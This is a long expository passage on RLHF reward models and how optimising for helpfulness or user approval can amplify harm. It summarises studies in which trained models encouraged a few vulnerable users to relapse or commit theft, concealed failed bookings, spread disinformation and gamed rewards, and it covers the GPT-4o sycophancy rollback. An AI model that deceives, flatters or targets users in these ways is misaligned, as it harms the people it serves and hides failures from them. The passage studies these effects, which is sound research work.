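Fitting the reward model turns these choices into differences in score. Suppose that a fraction *p* of annotators prefer a full answer to a refusal. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in score that fits their choices best is

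$$r(x, y_{\text{full}}) - r(x, y_{\text{refusal}}) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 80% of annotators choose the full answer, it should score 1.39 points higher than the refusal, and if 95% choose it, 2.94 points higher. Training approaches this gap gradually, through updates on individual choices. Each update increases the chosen answer's current lead, Δ, in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ). This factor is 0.5 when the two answers have equal scores and 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by two points. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore have the largest effect. If the model starts out favouring refusals, its strongest corrections come from pairs in which annotators chose the answer that complied.

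The reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it learns features that predict the annotators' choices in general, such as whether an answer is complete, well organised and on topic, rather than memorising a separate score gap for each prompt. An answer to a new harmful request can therefore score highly even if no annotator saw anything like it.

The fit can be quite accurate, but that doesn't make the scores any safer. The first helpfulness reward model that Dai and colleagues trained predicted 78% of the choices in held-out pairs. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were also very well calibrated. When the scores implied an 80% chance that people would choose an answer, people chose it about 80% of the time.

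For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta scored safe and unsafe answers with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Some unsafe answers scored high on helpfulness and low on safety, while some safe answers had the reverse pattern. This conflict was one of Meta's reasons for training separate models.

### A reward model with no ranking to apply

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a helpful-only reward model on data that contained no unsafe requests, so its scores for refusing or answering such requests depended entirely on how it generalised from other requests.

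To examine those scores, the researchers took prompts that called for a firm refusal and generated four answers to each: an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals (for example, with a judgemental tone or an illogical change of subject), and an answer containing the disallowed content. Some prompts draw higher scores than others whatever the answer, so the researchers subtracted the ideal refusal's score from the other three and plotted the differences as a histogram.

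The reward model's score distributions for disallowed answers, faulty refusals and ideal refusals overlapped and showed no separation. Disallowed answers would have scored above zero if the model had learned to reward compliance, and below zero if it had learned to reward safety. Adding a reward based on explicit safety rules separated the three kinds of answer in the right order.

Overlapping scores across many prompts don't show that the reward model is indifferent on each one. It could favour the disallowed answer by two points on half the prompts and the refusal by two points on the rest, and the histogram would still show no overall preference. Mu and colleagues describe some of their reward models as sometimes preferring unsafe outputs. PPO compares answers to one prompt at a time, so it could still learn to comply on prompts where the reward model favours the disallowed answer. The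 histogram does make it unlikely that the reward model consistently favours harmful answers across all prompts.

### Models that prefer compliance without being taught to

Leaving harmful requests out of the comparisons doesn't always produce this lack of preference, as the worse-than-chance results of Bai and colleagues show. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They kept the number of comparisons at 42,000 and varied the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%.

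When a mixture left out one kind of comparison entirely, the models ranked that kind badly. The larger models' accuracy on it rose steeply once the mixture included some. These models could apparently learn from fairly few examples to treat the two kinds of request differently.

The same pattern is clearer on newer benchmarks. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, using only its helpfulness comparisons, only its harmlessness comparisons, or both. They tested the models on benchmarks including RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. A reward model is right about a pair if it scores the better answer higher.

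| RewardBench test | Better answer | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refusal | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Offensive requests | Refusal | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Do Not Answer | Refusal | 11.2% | 88.7% | 31.2% |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | Refusal | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, safe requests | Helpful answer | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

On dangerous requests, the helpfulness-only models scored the compliant answer above the refusal in more than 99% of pairs. The two table rows for XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that only sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, help explain why. The helpfulness-only models scored the answer higher in 88% of the unsafe cases and 91% of the safe ones, so they seem to have learned to favor answers over refusals almost regardless of the request. The harmlessness-only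 models learned the reverse and scored the refusal higher in 94% of the safe cases.

Ordinary helpfulness data could easily teach such a rule. When a user asks for a recipe and the model says that it can't help, annotators rightly mark the refusal down. After enough examples, an apology followed by "I can't" reliably predicts a bad answer, and a reward model that has seen few refusals in any other setting has little basis for scoring them differently when the user asks about bombs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reproduces an HH-RLHF pair in which the rejected answer politely declines to give out Senator Warren's home address. If the helpfulness comparisons include pairs like that one, they also directly trained the reward models to score refusals of harmful requests lower.

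Disabling neurons inside the models produced evidence that supports the idea of a general preference for answering. Tanwar and Atanasova set the activations of the 10% of neurons most active on helpfulness data to zero. In the helpfulness-only models, accuracy on dangerous requests rose from 0.2% to 14%, while accuracy on XSTest's safe requests dropped by 21 percentage points. The neurons that raised the score of a useful reply also raised the score of a dangerous one. But 14% is far below chance, so these neurons account for only part of the preference.

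The models that learned from both kinds of comparison were better at recognising when to refuse, but they still got most of the dangerous requests wrong. Their small size may explain much of this failure. The researchers used versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards, and Bai and colleagues had found that larger models lose less performance when they learn both goals together. The reversal in the helpfulness-only models is harder to explain by size, because it also appeared in Bai and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model.

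It is uncertain why OpenAI's reward model showed no such reversal. It was much larger than Tanwar and Atanasova's models, and its developers had excluded unsafe requests from the comparisons. Its training data may also have contained fewer needless refusals for annotators to mark down. The tests differed too. Mu and colleagues looked at the spread of scores, while the other two studies counted how often the model picked the correct response from a pair.

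Developers can find out which kind of reward model they have without settling this question. As Mu and colleagues point out, they can check the reward before any reinforcement learning by scoring matched refusals and harmful answers and counting how often the harmful answer scores higher. Developers should count prompt by prompt and test more and less detailed versions of each harmful answer.

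## When the reward is the user's approval

Instead of paying annotators, developers can collect free ratings from a chatbot's own users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased the user, so a reward based on these ratings measures only how helpful the answer seemed to the user at that moment. Like other helpfulness-only rewards, it leaves out harm to other people, and it also leaves out harm to the user.

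*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why people might approve of answers that hurt them. Many people like flattery and agreement. People usually rate an answer before any bad consequences appear. They also can't see everything an assistant does, so they may, for example, reward it for saying it booked a flight when the booking failed.

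Paid annotators have some of the same weaknesses, but a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. A user's messages and stored profile can reveal a lot about them, so the model can learn what wins approval from a particular kind of person.

### Four simulated services

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on such approval. They built four simulated environments, which a 2026 study reuses.

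| Environment | Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a strong urge, for example to take drugs or steal | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Answers that didn't mention an error | To claim success, discourage the booking or carry on as if nothing had failed |
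| Action-advice | A user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking | Advice that led to the action, which the simulation made a good experience | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals their political views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated roughly 128,000 opening situations for the environments. Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct simulated most of the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. In action-advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the answers instead, because the researchers found Llama too unrealistic. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

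The policy was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety. The researchers trained it with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), an algorithm that makes answers labelled good more likely and answers labelled bad less likely. In each round, the policy held new conversations, the simulated users rated them, and KTO updated the policy on the highest-rated and lowest-rated ones. The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

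Before training, the model rarely behaved badly, apart from some poor advice in action-advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy-talk example, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to hide it. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same kind of training.

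Unlike PPO, KTO needs only a label of good or bad instead of a score, which suits thumbs data because users rarely rate two answers to the same prompt. Williams and colleagues still expect the same problem under any optimiser, because they trace it to the feedback. If encouraging a relapse gets higher ratings than discouraging one, a method that raises ratings should make encouragement more common. Their early experiments with a version of expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results, though training was slower and less reliable.

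This argument is persuasive about the direction of change but less informative about its size. With PPO, a strong KL penalty or a short training run might keep harmful answers from becoming common. The researchers expect better optimisers to make manipulation more effective, but they didn't test PPO.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Many people who confide in a chatbot would welcome a hard truth rather than encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy-talk users into two groups. "Gameable" users had profiles describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The other users had more independent profiles and rewarded sound advice.

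Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The prompt includes the user's profile, so the policy can answer the two groups differently. Doing so earns the highest average reward, because encouragement gains reward with gameable users and loses it with the rest. Making the gameable group smaller gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but doesn't change which answer those users reward.

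The model could learn which users to target even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable. When the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, the model learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to infer each user's type from the conversation, and it often guessed wrong. In that setting, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

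A test that averages over all users could easily miss such behaviour. If a model gives harmful advice to 2% of users and good advice to everyone else, the overall rate of harm is only 2%. The researchers tested their trained models with two standard measures of sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with people at the expense of accuracy. These measure whether a model changes its answers to quiz questions when the user suggests an answer, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. A third test measured toxic language.

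Scores on these tests often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. With 2% gameable users, the differences from the original model disappeared. The test prompts didn't include the personal details that triggered the harmful advice. But the behaviour did carry over to new topics and sometimes to other environments. For example, the model trained on action-advice also lied about bookings.

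The researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before each reply. It almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, though its reasoning often showed a willingness to deceive. When a gameable user was three days off methamphetamine and worried about his job, the model reasoned that a small dose would help him. It urged an otherwise identical user with a less dependent profile not to relapse.

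### Two remedies that can backfire

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety data into every round of training. They used comparisons from HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, with the preferred answers as good examples and the rejected ones as bad. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. But it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests might think the remedy had worked. The remedy may have failed because general safety comparisons contain nothing like the gameable users' profiles, so they don't directly counter what the model learned about those users.

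The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini filter the conversations and veto harmful ones, however much the user had liked them. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a longer list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a veto for anything above 2. They also tried using vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

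In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that the judge had accepted. The filter may also have failed partly because discarding a conversation doesn't penalise the behaviour in it. However, using the vetoed conversations as bad examples, which does add a penalty, didn't solve the problem either.

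The filter backfired in the booking-assistance task. It could stop the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all. The judge often missed this, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. Filtered training favours answers that please the user and pass the judge, and subtle manipulation can do both. A user will probably discover eventually that a booking was never made, but may never realise that the chatbot talked them out of a trip because its booking tool had failed.

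### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

Approval can also be a purchase, a vote or a click. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who chose between two messages on the same subject.

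The researchers compared two training methods, neither of them PPO. With rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate whichever message most of the audience preferred. With text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content. The results below are for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Share of choices won against the untrained model | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
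|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

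Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. Both models also used populist rhetoric more often in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts. This happened even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing results from different models or training methods. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. Some of the percentage increases also start from very low rates. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about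 three more misleading pitches across 1,024 test products.

Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training, so competition for an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful. The results also varied with the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members by age, education and income instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

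### Whether simulated users exaggerate the problem

One objection to both studies is that the researchers designed the audiences. A simulated user told to reward bad advice will do so more dependably than a real person. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. Their booking tool always fails, and in action-advice a user who takes the harmful action has a good experience.

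They reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, and did not try to estimate how common it would be. The result with 2% gameable users is central to this reply because it means the model might still learn to exploit a few users even if most give sensible feedback. They also argue that repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be costly and might be unethical. They cite a separate 2024 study in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

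The reply supports the possibility, but it is a weaker guide to what happens in a commercial product, where feedback is sparse and noisy and developers usually combine it with other rewards. El and Zou add that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. They tested their sales result on human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated figure. This supports the simulated gain in sales, but doesn't show whether buyers would have rejected a misleading pitch if they had known the facts.

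### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, which had made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". It described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of training. A longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a reward signal based on those ratings.

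The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, in comments quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

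The checks before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval should do well in it.

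OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Its accounts are good evidence that a reward for approval can contribute to harm in a real product. They don't show how much it contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison of the model with and without the new signal.

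### What real users reward

An experiment at Meta comes closer to that comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict how likely any answer was to receive a heart.

They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three were rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model repeatedly generated four answers to a prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, with a KL penalty, so this was not PPO either. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7% and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%.

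However, the helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and the safety score fell by a similar amount at both. Han and colleagues explain that optimising for hearts leaves less room to improve anything else, which resembles OpenAI's account of a weakened main signal. The heart model also sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering the training data for this bias helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

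The most visible reward hack, saying goodbye too early, was harmless. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and the model trained with the higher weight began ending conversations too soon. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn. The researchers didn't report the kind of manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. But their model also had a safety reward, and they looked mainly at average scores and sample conversations, which could miss harm to a small group.

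*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about harm to users. It looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, found in fewer than one in a thousand.

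The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or moral judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and many of those users expressed regret. People seem to withhold approval when they notice the harm, and a false belief is hard to notice for the person who holds it.

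These ratings can't show that the risky answers caused the approval. Each one covers a whole conversation, and the same user might have liked a more careful answer just as much. People who seek validation may also give higher ratings in general.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a more broadly trained reward model would correct the problem. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, such as requests to settle a personal moral question. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected among them with a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly for a high score did not substantially change the share of risky answers. This reward model didn't favour risky answers as strongly as the raw user ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them.

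## Why optimisation magnifies what the reward leaves out

A mild preference in a reward model can cause a large change in the policy. The size of the change depends on the gap between two answers' scores, how often the reference model already gives the higher-scoring answer, and the KL coefficient β. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution for each prompt, so the combined effect of these three can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

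### The solution of the KL-penalised objective

Take a single prompt *x*, and suppose that training could set the probability of every answer freely. The best policy, as Liu and colleagues write it in their survey, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

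The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(*r*/β) and divides by *Z* so the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives *r* = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

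The term β log *Z* is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets KL-penalised fine-tuning as an update of beliefs. The reference model is the prior, and the reward is the evidence about which answers are good. If the reward measures only helpfulness, it has no separate term for safety, so any caution in the final policy comes from the reference model, except where cautious answers also score well.

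### A model that refuses 95% of the time

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and complies 5% of the time. The reward model gives compliance a score of 2 and refusal a score of 0. The formula then gives these results:

| KL coefficient β | Odds of complying multiplied by | Share of answers that comply | Expected reward | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
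| Reference model | 1 | 5% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 28% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 74% | 1.48 | 1.66 |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 99.9% | 2.00 | 2.99 |

At β = 0.5, for example, compliance has a weight of 0.05 × e⁴ = 2.73 and refusal keeps its weight of 0.95, so compliance makes up 2.73/3.68, or 74%, of the answers.

Compliance becomes more likely than refusal once β falls below 2/ln 19, or about 0.68. Stronger refusal training before reinforcement learning lowers this threshold, but only slowly. If the reference model complied once in a thousand times instead of once in twenty, the threshold would still be 0.29.

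The Bradley–Terry formula links these numbers to the annotators' preferences. If a fraction *p* of annotators prefer compliance, a perfectly fitted reward model multiplies the policy's odds of complying by (*p*/(1 − *p*)) raised to the power 1/β. This multiplier equals the annotators' odds at β = 1, and those odds to the twentieth power at β = 0.05, the value used for PPO-H. At β = 0.05, a 55% to 45% preference for compliance would raise the policy's compliance from 5% to 74%.

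Wang and colleagues call the effect of strong optimisation on an imperfect score "optimization amplification" and treat it as one of three causes of reward hacking. The others are the detail lost when developers reduce many values to one score, and the way policies and evaluators adapt to each other during training.

### When harm rises with the reward

The same formula predicts when optimisation will make any particular behaviour more common. Let *h*(*x*, *y*) measure the harm in an answer, for instance 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger optimisation. For a given prompt, the expected harm is

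$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[h] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\, h(x,y)}{\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}$$

Differentiating this fraction with respect to λ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[h] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[h\,r] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[h]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(h, r)$$

The covariance is positive when the policy's higher-scoring answers also tend to be more harmful. Expected harm therefore rises only while reward and harm are positively correlated among the current policy's answers. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses this standard identity to track how optimisation shifts weight towards hard cases.

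Replacing *h* with the reward turns the covariance into a variance, which can't be negative. Stronger optimisation therefore never lowers the expected reward, but it can increase or decrease harm.

In the refusal example, the covariance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the share of answers that comply. It is 0.095 at the start, peaks at 0.5 when half the answers comply, and is close to zero at the end. Compliance thus rises slowly at first and then much faster, so a test early in training could miss most of the change.

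Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an expression for the total change between the reference model and the optimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[h] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(h,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

They applied the algebra to agreement with users' false beliefs, and found that reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. The algebra also applies to any other behaviour that *h* can measure, including compliance with dangerous requests.

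The rule also allows for runs in which harm doesn't rise. The reward model behind OpenAI's Helpful-PPO gave refusals and disallowed answers similar scores overall. If that was also true on individual prompts, the covariance was near zero, and the reward didn't consistently push the model towards either kind of response.

Scores have to be compared within each prompt because the formula normalises each prompt separately, so it doesn't matter whether responses to harmful requests score lower than responses to ordinary ones.

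Harmful answers can become rarer under mild optimisation and then more common as optimisation continues, because exponential weights give great influence to a few very high scores. Suppose that 95% of the reference model's answers are refusals scoring 1, 4.5% are clumsy harmful answers scoring 0, and 0.5% are expert harmful answers scoring 3. Harmful answers score only 0.3 on average, so their share first falls from 5% to 4.1% at β = 2. It then rises to 5.3% at β = 1, 23% at β = 0.5 and 99% at β = 0.2. A reward could therefore look safe in a short pilot run when a longer run would show the opposite.

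### Rewards that omit something of value

The covariance rule doesn't explain why harm and reward would be positively correlated. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses one general cause: the qualities a reward includes may compete for resources with those it omits.

In one theoretical model, a person cares about several attributes, but the proxy reward covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, such as time, money or attention, which limits how far they can all increase together. An optimiser increases the proxy reward step by step until the reward approaches its highest possible value.

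If optimisation of the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources for an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If all four start at 5, total utility is 20. A system rewarded only for the sum of revenue and engagement does best by raising each to about 7.1 and letting the other two fall to zero. Its reward rises from 10 to 14.1, while total utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

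Gains elsewhere might make up for an omitted attribute falling to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also identify conditions under which the overall loss can grow without limit. Diminishing returns, where each further increase in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses, are sufficient, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Early optimisation may then do some good, but later steps produce tiny gains in the proxy and larger losses elsewhere.

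These assumptions only partly fit language models. An answer to the question about serial killing can't both supply the instructions and withhold them, so helpfulness to that user does compete with harmlessness. But a bread recipe doesn't become more helpful by becoming more dangerous, so it doesn't involve the trade-off the proof depends on. Harmlessness as usually measured also has a lower limit, since the harmless rate can't drop below zero. And the theoretical model has no KL penalty to stop the optimiser short of the maximum. The result is therefore a reason to expect harm on requests where the two goals conflict, but not on requests in general.

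Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitable proxy is safe to optimise if the optimiser must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. A KL penalty is a poor substitute for this rule because it penalises change regardless of which attributes are affected. They also show that a person can keep utility rising by regularly updating the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. This works only if the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates.

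### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues proved, without assuming any competition for resources, that two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. This is a much stronger requirement than ranking all answers identically.

Suppose three answers to a prompt score 0, 1 and 3 on the proxy and 0, 2 and 3 on the true reward, so both rewards rank them in the same order. A policy that always gives the middle answer scores 1 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. A policy that gives the worst or the best answer with equal probability averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

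The theorem holds for any set of policies that includes all the small variations around at least one of them. Skalse and colleagues point out that this covers the set of policies with nearly the highest proxy reward and the set of nearly deterministic policies. It also covers the policies allowed by any limit on the KL divergence from a reference model that gives every answer some probability. A tight limit can keep the damage small, but the proxy is still hackable. If only a finite number of policies are available, safe proxies that aren't exact copies of the true reward always exist.

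The covariance rule identifies one case in which a hackable proxy doesn't lead to hacking. If the proxy and the true reward rank the answers to a prompt in the same order, their covariance can't be negative under any policy. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective then earns at least as much true reward on that prompt as the reference model. The coin toss remains possible in principle, but raising λ doesn't lower the true reward. This guarantee no longer holds whenever a helpfulness-only reward scores dangerous instructions above a refusal that the designers would have preferred.

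### What the KL penalty guarantees

The KL penalty limits how far the optimal policy moves from the reference model. The reference model has zero penalty, so the optimal policy's gain in reward over it must be at least as large as the optimal policy's penalty. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model therefore can't exceed that gain divided by β.

A small divergence from the reference model on a prompt also limits how much the model's behaviour can change on that prompt, however wrong the reward model is. If the reference model complies 5% of the time, a divergence of 0.1 allows compliance to rise to at most about 17%.

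The objective averages the divergence over all prompts. In the refusal example, raising compliance from 5% to 99.9% produces a divergence of about 3 on the harmful prompt. If one prompt in a hundred is like this, the change adds only 0.03 to the average. A developer who monitors only the average could easily miss that the model has almost stopped refusing harmful prompts.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study how often the error takes extreme values. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence from that model arbitrarily close to zero.

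A policy can raise its average reward by making answers with extreme scores slightly more likely. Suppose the original policy scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, so it scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ answers. A new policy that does so once in 100,000 answers raises the average reward by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.0003. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so if the extreme scores come from errors, the true reward barely changes.

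Light-tailed errors are less dangerous. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without bound if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched directly for text that the larger model overrated. Using the best example they found in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could not search all possible text, so worse examples may exist.

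Light-tailed error offers little reassurance when the reward omits harm. Suppose the true reward is helpfulness minus some multiple of harm, while the proxy is helpfulness alone. The error is then the omitted harm term, which is not independent of the true reward, so the theorem about light-tailed error doesn't apply because it assumes independence. In the refusal example, the only possible scores are 0 and 2, so there is no heavy tail, yet refusals almost disappear. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true reward explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

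*Correlated Proxies* offers a guarantee that doesn't require independence. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference model, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be their standard deviations there. As before, *J*₁ is the average proxy reward and *J*₂ is the average true reward. If ρ is positive, then

$$\frac{J_2(\pi) - J_2(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{J_1(\pi) - J_1(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_1} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

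The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π/π_ref − 1 under the policy π, where π_ref is the reference policy. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. If χ² is 4, the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any true improvement.

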